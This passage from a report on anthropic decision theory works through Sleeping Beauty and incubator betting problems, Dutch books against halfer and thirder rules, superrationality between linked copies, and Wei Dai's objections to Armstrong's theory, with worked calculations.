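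An evidential thirder values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 2 × 5 = 0, so she takes it for the extra cents. If the coin lands heads, she wins $15 and loses $20. If it lands tails, she loses $15 and wins $5 twice. Either way, she loses about $5. An evidential halfer and a causal thirder would both refuse the waking bet, since each counts the second waking only once. A causal halfer would refuse it too, but she is vulnerable to a different Dutch book, which Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004.

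Briggs also compared how accurate the two answers are. Suppose Beauty gives heads a probability of *h* at each waking, and we measure her inaccuracy as the square of the difference between *h* and the truth, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If we add up the inaccuracy of every waking, the expected total is ½ × (1 − *h*)² + ½ × 2*h*², which is smallest at *h* = 1/3. If we instead average over the two wakings after tails, the 2 in front of *h*² disappears and the best answer is 1/2. So the choice between adding and averaging arises for beliefs as well, and Briggs proposed that causal decision theorists should add and evidential decision theorists should average.

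As Armstrong points out, the Dutch books work only if the people who take the bets act as one person over time, and copies that value only their own output need not act that way. If Beauty at one waking doesn't care what she wins or loses at the others, the combined loss doesn't matter to her. In the incubator case, no one exists yet to take the Sunday bet.

DiGiovanni defends even the combination that Briggs rejected, evidential decision theory with updating. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she cannot, she wakes with good reason to think that tails is more likely, and her decision settles what she does at the other waking. DiGiovanni sees no mistake in taking both facts into account, and no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. DiGiovanni admits that this doesn't refute someone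 who holds that a choice must be best by the prior probabilities.

Another argument is harder to answer. If Beauty should be a halfer because she is an evidential decision theorist, someone unsure which decision theory is right would have to adjust her credence about the coin to reflect that uncertainty. And because the Dutch books work only if she cares about the money at other wakings, someone who became less altruistic might also have to change her credence. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that beliefs about what has happened should depend on ethics. The argument supports settling one's beliefs on other grounds, but it doesn't favour SIA over SSA.

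### When updating gives the best policy

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2024) give the most general version of the argument for pairing evidential decision theory with halfing. Their halfer rules out worlds that contain nobody in her situation and otherwise leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. They prove that this pairing leads to the best policy *ex ante*. As DiGiovanni understands it, the proof requires that agents act identically if and only if they have the same evidence, and that each cares about the others' payoffs as much as her own.

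An agent that values only its own boxes violates the second condition, and one of DiGiovanni's examples shows how much this matters. Ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. If a coin lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish person who finds herself in a red jacket but keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 expects to gain ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2, so she accepts.

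Judged from the start, this is a bad policy for her. The chance that the coin lands heads and she gets a jacket is 5%, so she expects 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, a loss of 25 cents. If she instead updates on having a jacket, the probability of heads falls to 1/11, and she declines. So a selfish person who was there all along loses money by refusing to update, and updating gives her the best policy.

The first condition can fail too. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) argues that both halfers and thirders are vulnerable to a Dutch book if an act is evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information. Conitzer elsewhere describes a related game that halfers lose, with payoffs that fit the following story. In the first of three equally likely worlds, Beauty wakes once in a white room. In the second she wakes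 once in a black room, and in the third she wakes once in each. Left pays 3 at the single waking in the first two worlds, and Right pays 2 at each waking in the third.

In the white room, a halfer rules out the second world and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. She values Left at ½ × 3 = 1.5. She expects to reason the same way in a black room, so she values Right at ½ × (2 + 2) = 2 and chooses it. But judged from the start, always choosing Right is worth only 4/3, while always choosing Left is worth 2. If she counted only the payment at her present waking, she would compare 1.5 with 1 and correctly choose Left. A commenter raised a similar example against Armstrong's claim that SIA with individual impact matches SSA with total impact. Armstrong accepted that SSA's probabilities in that example depended on the choice of reference class.

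Causal decision theory with thirding has its own weakness, which is that it can approve a policy when a better one exists. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats it as an equilibrium concept, alongside evidential decision theory with a generalised form of halfing. In an equilibrium, the agent has no reason to depart from its policy at any one decision. In the game where Beauty wakes three times, always pressing Right is an equilibrium that pays $100, but pressing Right with a probability of about 15% has an expected payment of about $221. This problem cannot arise if each copy's output has a fixed value, as in the boxes-and-crosses problem, because no copy's best choice then depends on what the others do.

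An agent that is unsure of its location may act as if it controlled a copy's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is already inside. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that thinks it may be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. Taking one box could then cause the predictor to put the million in, so causal decision theory might recommend it. But a simulated agent has this reason only if it cares about the money the real agent will receive, which it doesn't if it values only its own winnings and doesn't count the real agent as itself.

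Philosophers also continue to look for arguments that don't involve betting. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty has dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they have woken her today, which is certain if the coin landed tails but not if it landed heads, so her probability for heads should fall below 1/2. That probability falls to 1/3 if, while dreaming, she thought it was equally likely to be either day, whichever way the coin landed. The argument targets halfers who follow David Lewis. It uses only principles they accept to show that the probability falls below 1/2, and adds assumptions about the dream to reach the exact figure.

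The dreamer, like the gnome in its cell, already exists when the evidence arrives. The argument is harder to apply to the incubator, because nobody is asleep in the empty room after heads. Someone the incubator has just created has no earlier probability to revise, and must still decide whether to count "I might not have existed" as a possibility.

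## When copies affect one another, or outputs do not simply add up

In the boxes-and-crosses problem, neither copy's actions affect what the other can make. In other problems, copies may share materials or compete for the same prize. An agent that values only its own output then has a selfish reason to care what its copy chooses, and the impersonal replacement depends more on the assumption that their decisions are linked.

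### Why selfish and impersonal copies rank policies alike

Suppose a world contains *N* copies that all follow policy *d*, and let *u*ᵢ(*d*) be the expected utility of the copy in position *i*. This utility may depend on what every copy does. If the positions are symmetric, swapping two copies changes nothing except which of them gets which payoff, so *u*ᵢ(*d*) is the same for every *i*. It therefore equals the average:

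*u*ᵢ(*d*) = (*u*₁(*d*) + *u*₂(*d*) + … + *u*_N(*d*))/*N*.

A copy that wants as much as possible for itself and a copy that wants as much as possible for everyone therefore agree about which common policy is best, however much the copies help or hinder each other. This holds within a single world, but if the number of copies differs between worlds, the agent still needs a weight for each world.

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, prove that players who use the same strategy in a symmetric game all get the same expected payoff, even if the strategy involves chance. Their proof is part of a formalisation of Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Hofstadter argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners in the same situation will all reach the same answer, so each should consider only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike and choose the best of those. *Common Counterfactual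 Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) adds that superrational players' choices match because their reasoning is identical, not because one choice causes another.

In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", each of *n* people decides whether to send a letter. If exactly one person sends one, that person wins $1,000,000. Otherwise nobody wins anything, so one player's letter can ruin another's chance of winning. Tohmé and Viglizzo calculate that the best common strategy is to send a letter with probability 1/*n*. With 20 people, each then has about a 1.9% chance of winning, for an expected gain of about $18,900. People who cared only that somebody won would choose the same probability, because the chance that somebody wins is always 20 times each person's own chance.

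The equation can also hold when the positions are unequal, provided that each copy is equally likely to be in any of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet. Each gets 2 if they go together to their own favourite, 1 if they go together to the other's, and 0 if they go separately. Tohmé and Viglizzo use this game to show that superrationality can fail without symmetry, since no common strategy is best for both players. (They give 1/3 and 2/3 as the players' preferred probabilities of choosing boxing. Those are actually the worst for each player, and the best are 1 and 0, but the players still disagree.) A copy equally likely to be either player would expect 1.5 if both copies always chose boxing, and the same if both always chose ballet. In each case, this equals the average payoff of the two players.

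Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, make the same point about agents whose designers must program them before knowing their roles. If every agent is equally likely to get every role, choosing a plan is a symmetric game, even if the roles are very different. Emmons and colleagues call this situation the veil of ignorance, after Rawls and Harsanyi.

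### Passing material to the other copy

Selfish and impersonal copies can still disagree about a change that only one copy makes. In a small game worked out for this report, copies A and B each have enough material for one box. Each copy can make its box or pass the material to the other copy, whose tools suit it better and who can make two boxes from it.

| A's choice | B's choice | Boxes A makes | Boxes B makes | Half the total | Half of A's lead over B |
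|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pass | Keep | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Keep | Pass | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Keep | Keep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that counts every box should pass its material on, because doing so removes one box from the total and adds two, whatever the other copy does. This holds under both causal and evidential decision theory, so it doesn't matter whether the agent takes account of any link between the two decisions.

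An agent that values only the boxes it makes itself loses one box by passing its material to its copy, and gains nothing from the two boxes the copy makes with it. If the agent treats its copy's choice as fixed, it keeps the material, and two such agents end up with one box each. If their decisions are linked and the agent takes this into account, it passes the material, because it will make two boxes if both pass and only one if both keep.

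An observer who uses the impersonal replacement will therefore correctly predict what a selfish agent does if the agent reasons from the link, but not otherwise. In the boxes-and-crosses problem, the agent could ignore its copy's choice, but here that choice determines how many boxes the agent itself can make.

To pass, the selfish agent also needs to be fairly confident that its copy will choose as it does. Suppose it follows evidential decision theory and assigns this a probability of *r*. It expects 2*r* boxes from passing and *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r* from keeping, so it passes only if *r* is above 3/4.

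### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The table describes a prisoner's dilemma, with passing as cooperation and keeping as defection. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself in a single round, because defecting gives a better result whatever the copy does. Others object that the two actions must match, so mutual cooperation is the best result available. The paper agrees with the second group and argues that someone programming an agent that will face a perfect copy should not make it follow causal decision theory.

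Linked decisions also differ from decisions coordinated by a common signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device gives each player advice, and no player can do better by ignoring it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is both players always defecting. A player advised to cooperate would gain by defecting alone, but a linked copy cannot defect alone.

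Economists have studied players who reason as if their decisions were linked. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes John Roemer's "Kantian equilibrium", in which players care only about their own payoffs but assume that if they change strategy, everyone else will change in proportion. The paper contrasts this with Berge equilibrium, in which each player in a two-player game does what is best for the other. Both ideas lead to passing in the material game. The paper also cites a 2023 result that efficient Berge equilibria in symmetric games are generically Kantian equilibria, so concern for others and a selfish rule of acting alike often lead to the same outcome.

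The paper also discusses an intermediate type of agent, which Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull call *Homo moralis*. This agent gives weight *κ* to what it would get if the other player did the same, and the remaining 1 − *κ* to what it actually gets. In the material game, passing gains it one box by the first measure and loses it one by the second, so it passes if *κ* is above 1/2.

The replacement creates a common-payoff game, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff. Emmons and colleagues remark that the prisoner's dilemma can't be made into a symmetric game of this kind without losing its essential structure. In the material game, the replacement removes the temptation to keep one's material while the other copy passes.

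They also prove that in a common-payoff game with symmetric players, the best common policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose one player could raise the common payoff by switching to another act. Then all the players could move a very small amount of probability to that act. If the amount is small enough, the shift hardly ever changes more than one player's act at a time, so it raises the expected payoff. The original policy was therefore not the best common one.

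The Platonia dilemma shows why this requires a common payoff. Suppose all 20 people send a letter with probability 1/20, and each of them cares only that somebody wins. If one of them switched to always sending or never sending, the chance of a winner would still be about 38%, so nobody can improve on the common policy by changing only their own choice. But someone who wants the money personally, and treats the others' odds as fixed, has about a 38% chance of winning by sending a letter and no chance otherwise. That person will send one, and if all 20 reason this way, nobody wins.

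The theorem does not guarantee that impersonal agents will find the best common policy if they ignore the link. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, each so large that it needs both taxis. The payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same group and 0 if they split up. If both taxis choose by tossing a coin, the expected payoff is 1/2, and neither can raise it by changing its strategy alone. They would get 1 if both always went to the same group. Impersonal agents cannot get stuck in this way in the material game, because each gains by passing whatever the other does.

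### Selfishness as half concern and half rivalry

The last two columns of the table split A's own box count into half the total and half of A's lead over B. This is the same identity used in the halving trick, but here the copies can affect each other. Armstrong illustrates the second, rivalrous half with a separate character, Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies in the tails world have opposed aims.

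When Armstrong discussed it online, a critic called this way of dividing selfishness arbitrary. The critic said that Anti-Beauty existed only to cancel out the altruistic Beauty when the two were averaged, so it was no surprise that the averages worked, and asked why one shouldn't just model a selfish agent as selfish. The critic is right that the identity can't establish what a selfish agent should do, because it is arithmetic and holds for any two payoffs. But it does show where selfish and impersonal agents differ.

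Suppose both copies are keeping their material and A alone switches to passing. Half the total rises by 0.5, but half of A's lead falls by 1.5, so A loses one box. If both switch, half the total rises by 1 and neither gets ahead, so A gains one box. Rivalry is therefore the only reason to keep the material, and that reason disappears when the copies act together. Armstrong similarly observes that identical agents never need to bargain, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense if both follow the same strategy.

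With *N* copies, an agent's own output is the average output plus its lead over the average. These leads always add up to zero, and if the copies follow the same policy in symmetric positions, each copy's expected lead is also zero.

The link also makes the exact degree of selfishness matter less. Let *k* be the value that A gives to a box made by B, compared with 1 for its own. If A treats B's choice as fixed, passing changes the value to A by 2*k* − 1, so A passes only if *k* is above 1/2. If the two choices are linked, passing raises each copy's output from one box to two, and A gains 1 + *k*. A then passes even if it places no value on B's boxes. It has no reason to pass only if *k* is −1 or lower, meaning that it dislikes each of B's boxes at least as much as it values each of its own.

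### Agents that are similar but not identical

Two agents that are not identical can't assume that they will decide alike. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent looks for a self-confirming linking between their decisions, which is one that comes true if both agents believe it. The agent adopts this linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the prior probabilities of the possible worlds.

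Suppose A and B can each make ten boxes from their own material. B could make 20 boxes from A's material, and A could make 12 from B's. If both believe that they will choose alike, A expects to make 12 boxes if they exchange materials and ten if they don't, while B expects to make 20 or ten. Both therefore give their material to the other, which makes their belief true.

Now suppose B's material would make only eight boxes in A's hands. If both still believe that they will choose alike, A keeps its material, because eight is fewer than ten, while B passes. Their choices differ, so the belief is false and they can't use it. The impersonal sum is still higher if both pass, at 28 boxes rather than 20, so an observer who relied on it would wrongly predict that A passes. But if neither agent knew whether it was A or B, and thought both equally likely, each would expect 14 boxes from a policy of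 passing. The replacement would then predict correctly again.

Copies' decisions can be linked at some prices and not at others. In one of Armstrong's examples, the buyers of the incubator's coupons are all devoted to the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. The belief that both buyers will decide alike is self-confirming if the price is below two thirds of a pound or more than 5p above that.

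Between those prices, the agents can decide differently because they assume that they will decide alike. Suppose the price is 68p and only one agent likes the colour. If both make the assumption, each expects the two purchases to lose the cause 2p on average (½ × (−0.68) + ½ × 2 × 0.32). The agent that likes the colour buys anyway for its own pleasure, and the other refuses. If neither makes the assumption, both refuse, because a single coupon isn't worth 68p to either.

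For the same reason, having nearly the same program is not enough. Suppose two agents differ only in that one has an extra rule telling it to treat agents with its program as linked to it. Without using the rule, it may correctly predict that both will choose alike. But if it then acts on that prediction, it may do something the other agent won't.

Two agents may also have several self-confirming linkings to choose from, and these may divide the gains differently. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide the gains. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) is another attempt to extend superrational reasoning to non-symmetric games.

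It is less clear why an agent should accept a linking at all. Armstrong imagines a magical brand that makes its bearers cooperate with one another. A causal decision theorist who already faces the other agent has no reason to take the brand, but a common ancestor of the two would want both to have it. People who can commit themselves in advance can achieve something similar. Armstrong adds that causal decision theorists have their own self-confirming linking, since each assumes that the other will maximise utility as if their decisions were independent, and each then does so. Two selfish agents who adopt this linking will both keep their material, so a self-confirming linking need not lead to the best common policy.

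### Adding up utilities, not boxes

Armstrong's problems also assume that value is proportional to output, so two pounds or two boxes are worth twice as much as one. But an agent may value each additional box it makes less than the last. The replacement must then add up utilities calculated separately for each maker. Applying the same value curve to the total number of boxes can give a different answer.

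Suppose an agent values its own output at 1 per unit up to the first unit and 0.7 per unit beyond that, so two units are worth 1.7. Two linked copies can either each make 0.9 units for certain or both use a risky method that gives each an even chance of making two units or nothing. The outcomes are independent, so one copy may succeed while the other fails. These figures were also calculated for this report.

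The safe method is worth 0.9 to each maker and the risky one is worth ½ × 1.7 = 0.85, so an agent that values only its own output chooses the safe method. Adding up the two makers' utilities gives the same ranking, with 1.8 for the safe method and 1.7 for the risky one.

Suppose an observer instead applies the value curve to the copies' average output. Under the risky method, the average is two units with probability 1/4, one unit with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. Its expected value is

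¼ × 1.7 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.925,

which is more than the 0.9 from the safe method. The observer would wrongly predict that the agents will gamble. Applying the curve to total output leads to the same mistake, with 1.625 for the gamble and 1.56 for the safe method.

The mistake arises because pooling averages out risk that each copy still bears. When one copy makes two units and the other makes none, the average is one unit, but neither copy has made one unit. The error grows with more copies, because the average output gets closer to one unit and the gamble's pooled value approaches 1, while the gamble is still worth only 0.85 to each maker. Pooling would give the right answer if the copies always succeeded or failed together. With two copies, the pooled calculation recommends the safe method if the chance that they share a single random outcome is above 1/3, and the gamble if it is below.

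Harsanyi's chooser behind the veil avoids this mistake by averaging people's utilities, not their incomes.

Some agents do care about a pooled result, but they have a different preference. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it one vaccine, and button B gives them another. Button C gives the first vaccine to the original and the second to the copy. Exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one.

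If you want at least one of you to be immune, C is the best button because it guarantees this, whereas A and B each leave a 50% chance that neither of you is immune. If you care only about your own immunity, you are indifferent between the buttons, because each gives you a 50% chance. You are also indifferent if you care about the total number of immune people, because the expected number is one whichever button you both press.

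## When a copy learns which one it is

In the cases so far, the copies never find out which one they are. If one of them does, it no longer has the same evidence as the others, or an even chance of being either copy. Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, raised this difficulty in 2011. Armstrong had just argued that a selfish person in the incubator should pay up to 50p for the coupon that pays £1 on tails. Dai supposed that she is first told she is in Room 1, and asked how much she should then pay for a ticket that pays £1 on heads.

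### The ticket in Room 1

In this version, after heads, the machine creates one person, always in Room 1. After tails, there is one person in Room 1 and another in Room 2. Dai thought Armstrong's method implied a price of 50p for the heads ticket too, and that at least one of the two prices had to be wrong. Someone who accepted both would be open to a money pump, a Dutch book made of trades.

Armstrong replied that the answer depends on when she makes the decision. Suppose she doesn't yet know her room and is considering whether to commit herself to buying at price *x* if she turns out to be in Room 1. After heads she is certain to be there, and gains 1 − *x*. After tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so she expects to lose *x*/2. The commitment is worth

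½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*/2) = ½ − ¾*x*,

which is positive at any price below two thirds of a pound. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she is certain to pay. The purchase is then worth ½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*, and she wants to buy only below 50p.

On Armstrong's account, learning that she is in Room 1 changes what she values as well as what she knows. Before, she valued the tails world at the average of what the people in the two rooms would get. Afterwards, she counts only what the person in Room 1 gets. Armstrong accepted that she might be open to a money pump if she went back on her earlier commitment.

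Changes of this kind have received little attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) notes that decision theories usually hold utilities constant and so have no rule for updating them, but may need one if utilities can be self-locating. Still, it isn't obvious that her values have changed, since she wanted money for herself before the news and still does.

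### Does she lose money for certain?

Dai did not list the trades, and the obvious ones don't lose her money. Suppose she buys the tails coupon for 50p before she learns her room, and the heads ticket for 50p after she learns that she is in Room 1. She has spent £1 in total, and exactly one of the two pays £1, so she breaks even. If she is in Room 2, she has bought only the coupon and gains 50p.

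If she will also sell at these prices, she can lose money with no chance of a gain. If she sells the coupon first and then sells the heads ticket in Room 1, she breaks even in Room 1 and loses 50p in Room 2. Adding a bet on the room makes the loss certain. The table gives her gains and losses in pence. By her own estimate, each trade is slightly in her favour.

| Trade | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 |
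|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news, she sells the tails coupon for 51p | +51 | −49 | −49 |
| Before the news, she takes a bet that loses 12p in Room 1 and wins 37p in Room 2 | −12 | −12 | +37 |
| Knowing that she is in Room 1, she sells the heads ticket for 51p | −49 | +51 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −12 |

She values the first trade at ½ × 51 − ½ × 49 = 1p. The second is worth ½ × (−12) + ½ × ½ × (−12 + 37) = 0.25p, and the third is worth 1p at even odds. If she judges each trade on its own, she accepts them all and loses at least 10p.

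Dai's charge is therefore correct if the agent lowers her price for the heads ticket to 50p in Room 1. If she keeps to the price she would have committed to, she still values the ticket at 67p and won't sell it for 51p. An agent that foresaw the problem might bind or modify itself to keep the earlier price.

Each person makes all her own trades in one room, within a few minutes, and ends up poorer. A selfish person therefore can't dismiss the loss as somebody else's, the way she could if the bets were made in different wakings.

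### Three rules for the informed person

Philosophers disagree in the same way about what Sleeping Beauty should believe when she learns that it is Monday. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, distinguishes three camps, whose rules carry over to Room 1:

- Double halfers give heads a probability of 1/2 before and after the news. Both worlds contain someone in Room 1, so the news rules out neither world.
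- Thirders start with SIA. Ruling out Room 2 leaves two equally likely positions, so heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2.
- Lewisian halfers, who follow David Lewis, start with SSA. Ruling out Room 2 leaves odds of two to one, so heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

For someone who values only her own winnings, each final probability is also the most she will pay for the heads ticket. The informed person in Armstrong's reply follows the double halfer's rule, the only one that makes her reverse her earlier plan. A thirder would have committed to paying up to 50p and a Lewisian halfer up to two thirds of a pound, and both would still pay that much in Room 1.

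The Lewisian halfer's rule also agrees with Armstrong's halved function. If an observer counts each person's gain after tails at half value, the policy of buying the heads ticket in Room 1 is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − ¾*x*. Under the halfer's rule, a person who knows she is in Room 1 expects ⅔ × (1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = ⅔ − *x*. The policy's value is three quarters of hers because SSA gives her a 3/4 chance of being in Room 1, so both give the same highest price. This agreement requires the observer to keep halving after she learns her room, even though only one person in the tails world is then considering the ticket. Dividing by one instead would return the price to 50p.

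A physically selfish person doesn't face this problem, because she gives no value to a heads world that contains only her copy. The probability that the coin lands heads and she exists is 1/4, and so is the probability that it lands tails and she is in Room 1. Committing to buy is worth ¼ × (1 − *x*) − ¼*x*, so her highest price is 50p both before and after the news. Dai's challenge applies to the psychologically selfish person, whose impersonal replacement divides by the number of copies.

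### A fair coin that looks biased

The SSA rule avoids a sure loss, but a person in Room 1 who follows it bets as if a fair coin were twice as likely to have landed heads as tails. The result is stranger in the original Sleeping Beauty problem if the experimenters toss the coin after Monday's waking. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she concludes that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet has a 2/3 chance of landing heads.

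Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, points out that this belief also violates the Reflection Principle. Under this principle, if you are certain you will have a particular credence tomorrow, you should have it today. Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 2/3 once she learns it is Monday, but her credence on Sunday is still 1/2.

Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that this exposes her to a simple Dutch book. For example, she might buy a tails ticket for 49p on Sunday and a heads ticket for 66p once she knows that it is Monday, paying £1.15 in total to receive £1. This Dutch book doesn't work against the incubator's creatures because none of them exists before the toss. If one of them buys the tails ticket before she knows which room she is in, she loses 15p if she then learns that she is in Room 1 and buys the heads ticket, but gains 51p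 if she is in Room 2.

Double halfers can't entirely avoid the oddity either. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, the experimenters also toss a fair coin on Tuesday, which affects nothing. Beauty wakes without knowing the day and considers whether *today's* coin will land heads. There are two ways this can happen:

- Monday's coin lands heads. She wakes only on Monday, so today's coin is that one. A halfer gives this a probability of 1/2.
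- Monday's coin lands tails, Tuesday's lands heads, and today is Tuesday. If she thinks the two days equally likely after tails, this has a probability of ¼ × ½ = 1/8.

The total is 5/8, so a halfer of either kind thinks a fair coin is more likely than not to land heads, even if she is holding it. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Ackermans considers the 5/8 result especially awkward for double halfers, whose main reason for their view was that Beauty has no evidence to justify any answer but 1/2. He argues that thirders can explain why the two coins differ. By waking, Beauty learns that either Monday's coin landed tails or today is Monday, which is evidence about Monday's coin but not about today's.

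These figures are less troubling as weights than as beliefs. An average utilitarian who thinks every coin is fair would also pay up to 5/8 of a pound for a ticket on today's coin landing heads, because she cares about the average result across wakings. If Monday's coin lands heads, the ticket wins at the only waking. If Monday's lands tails and Tuesday's lands heads, it wins at one of two wakings, which counts as half a win.

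A selfish person in Room 1 has a harder time explaining her price this way. She knows she isn't the person in Room 2, and a pound she loses after tails is as much her own as a pound she gains after heads. Her only reason to count the loss at half value is that she would have done so before she knew which room she was in.

### When the lone person's room is random

In the debate with Beluga and Armstrong, lackofcheese described a case that looks similar but works differently. After heads, the lone person is now equally likely to be in cell B or cell C, and after tails there is one person in each. The offer is again the tails coupon, and a person who averages over the selves she might be pays up to 50p before she learns her cell.

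If she learns that she is in cell B, she no longer cares about the heads world in which only cell C has an occupant. In each of the other two worlds, only one person could be her, so she no longer has to average. Buying is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) − ¼*x* = ½ − ¾*x*, and her highest price rises to two thirds of a pound. The same happens if she learns that she is in cell C. lackofcheese found this odd because the cell doesn't affect the payoff.

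The table compares the two set-ups, giving the highest price for the tails coupon in each, in pounds.

| Rule | Lone person always in Room 1: before, then after learning "Room 1" | Lone person's room random: before, then after learning either room |
|---|---|---|
| Double halfer: discard worlds, keep the other odds | 1/2, then 1/2 | 1/2, then 2/3 |
| Start with SIA and condition | 2/3, then 1/2 | 2/3, then 2/3 |
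| Start with SSA and condition | 1/2, then 1/3 | 1/2, then 1/2 |

A person who starts with SSA and conditions on her position doesn't change her price, although lackofcheese attributed the jump to SSA. Her chance of being in cell B is 50% after either heads or tails, so learning that she is there gives her no evidence about the coin. Learning that cell B *has an occupant* would be evidence for tails, since this is certain after tails but only 50% likely after heads. The double halfer's rule uses her news only to discard whole worlds, so it treats learning that she is in cell B like learning that cell B has an occupant.

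That rule now leads to a sure loss even without a bet on the room. Before she knows her cell, she buys a heads ticket for 49p. Once she knows it, she buys the tails coupon for 66p, whichever cell she is in. She has paid £1.15 in total and receives £1.

Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024), in *Too clever by halving*, use the same set-up to argue against halfers in general. In their version, a second coin decides whether Beauty's only waking after heads is on Monday or Tuesday. They rely on the principle that if you would give a claim the same probability whether you learned that C is true or that C is false, you should give it that probability now. They argue that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 whether she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, and therefore also before she learns the day. On this view, the mistake is her original price of 50p, not the later one.

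This argument for 1/3 starts on Sunday, when Beauty knows that she may sleep through Monday. When she finds herself awake on Monday, she can rule out the case where the coin landed heads and she slept through that day, so she updates as usual. An SSA reasoner who stays at 1/2 has to reject this update. That is hard to defend for Beauty but easier for someone the incubator has just created, who had no earlier expectations to update. For that person, the principle counts against the double halfer's rule but not against SSA.

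Button and colleagues found another problem with the double halfer's rule, which philosophers also call compartmentalized conditioning. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days and sees a screen each time. The experimenters toss each of two fair coins twice. If a coin's first toss lands tails, its number never appears on the screen. If it lands heads, the second toss decides on which of the two days the number appears. When Beauty sees that coin 1's number is missing, the rule gives a probability that its first toss landed heads of 1/3 if coin 2's number is on the screen and 3/7 if it isn't, although the coins are independent.

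### Whom to average over

In Dai's other example, which involves no copies and no change in the number of people, an experimenter brings in 100 people from the street, tosses a fair coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the remaining person the opposite. You are one of the 100, you are selfish, and you hear "heads". You can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. Since 99 of the 100 people hear the truth, it seems natural to pay up to 99p.

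To get a price from an impersonal average, one has to decide whose gains to average. Suppose everyone who hears "heads" buys at price *x*.

- **Only those who heard "heads".** After heads, 99 people buy and gain 1 − *x* each, so the average gain is 1 − *x*. After tails, one person buys and the average loss is *x*. The expected value is ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and the highest price is 50p.
- **All 100 people.** After heads the average gain is 99(1 − *x*)/100, and after tails the average loss is *x*/100. The expected value is positive if 99(1 − *x*) is greater than *x*, so the highest price is 99p.

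Dai thought Armstrong's theory required the first average, and considered this a serious fault. An agent that used it would change its betting odds only if evidence ruled out a whole world. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen somewhere, no evidence would do that, and the agent would never learn from anything. Armstrong answered that he had meant the second average. He added that anyone who uses the first must account for people being much more likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads. Multiplying each world's average by the chance of hearing "heads" there restores the price of 99p.

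The first average is also bad for the person who uses it. If she values the ticket at 50p whenever she hears "heads", she will sell one for 51p. Her expected loss from this policy, calculated before the toss, is 24p (0.495 × (−0.49) + 0.005 × 0.51).

Averaging over everybody doesn't work in general, however, because in the incubator it would let bystanders affect a selfish person's price. So the average must include more people than those who share her present evidence, but it can't include everyone who exists.

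One rule that handles all these cases is to average over the positions she might have been in, given what she knew before the news, and to keep that group fixed afterwards. In Dai's second example the group contains all 100 people, since she might have been the one who heard a lie. In the incubator it contains the people in both rooms but no bystanders, because she knew she wasn't one. The result is SSA with this group as the reference class. It gives prices of two thirds of a pound for the heads ticket in Room 1, 50p for the tails coupon when the lone person's room is random, and 99p for Dai's second ticket.

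Armstrong's theory has its own reference class, the set of decisions that the agent can prove are linked to the one it is making. This definition alone doesn't settle whether the class includes people who hear "tails". They aren't deciding whether to buy after hearing "heads", but their zero gains must still count in the average. They belong to the class only if the decisions include conditional plans, such as "buy if I hear 'heads'", which all 100 people can adopt before they hear anything.

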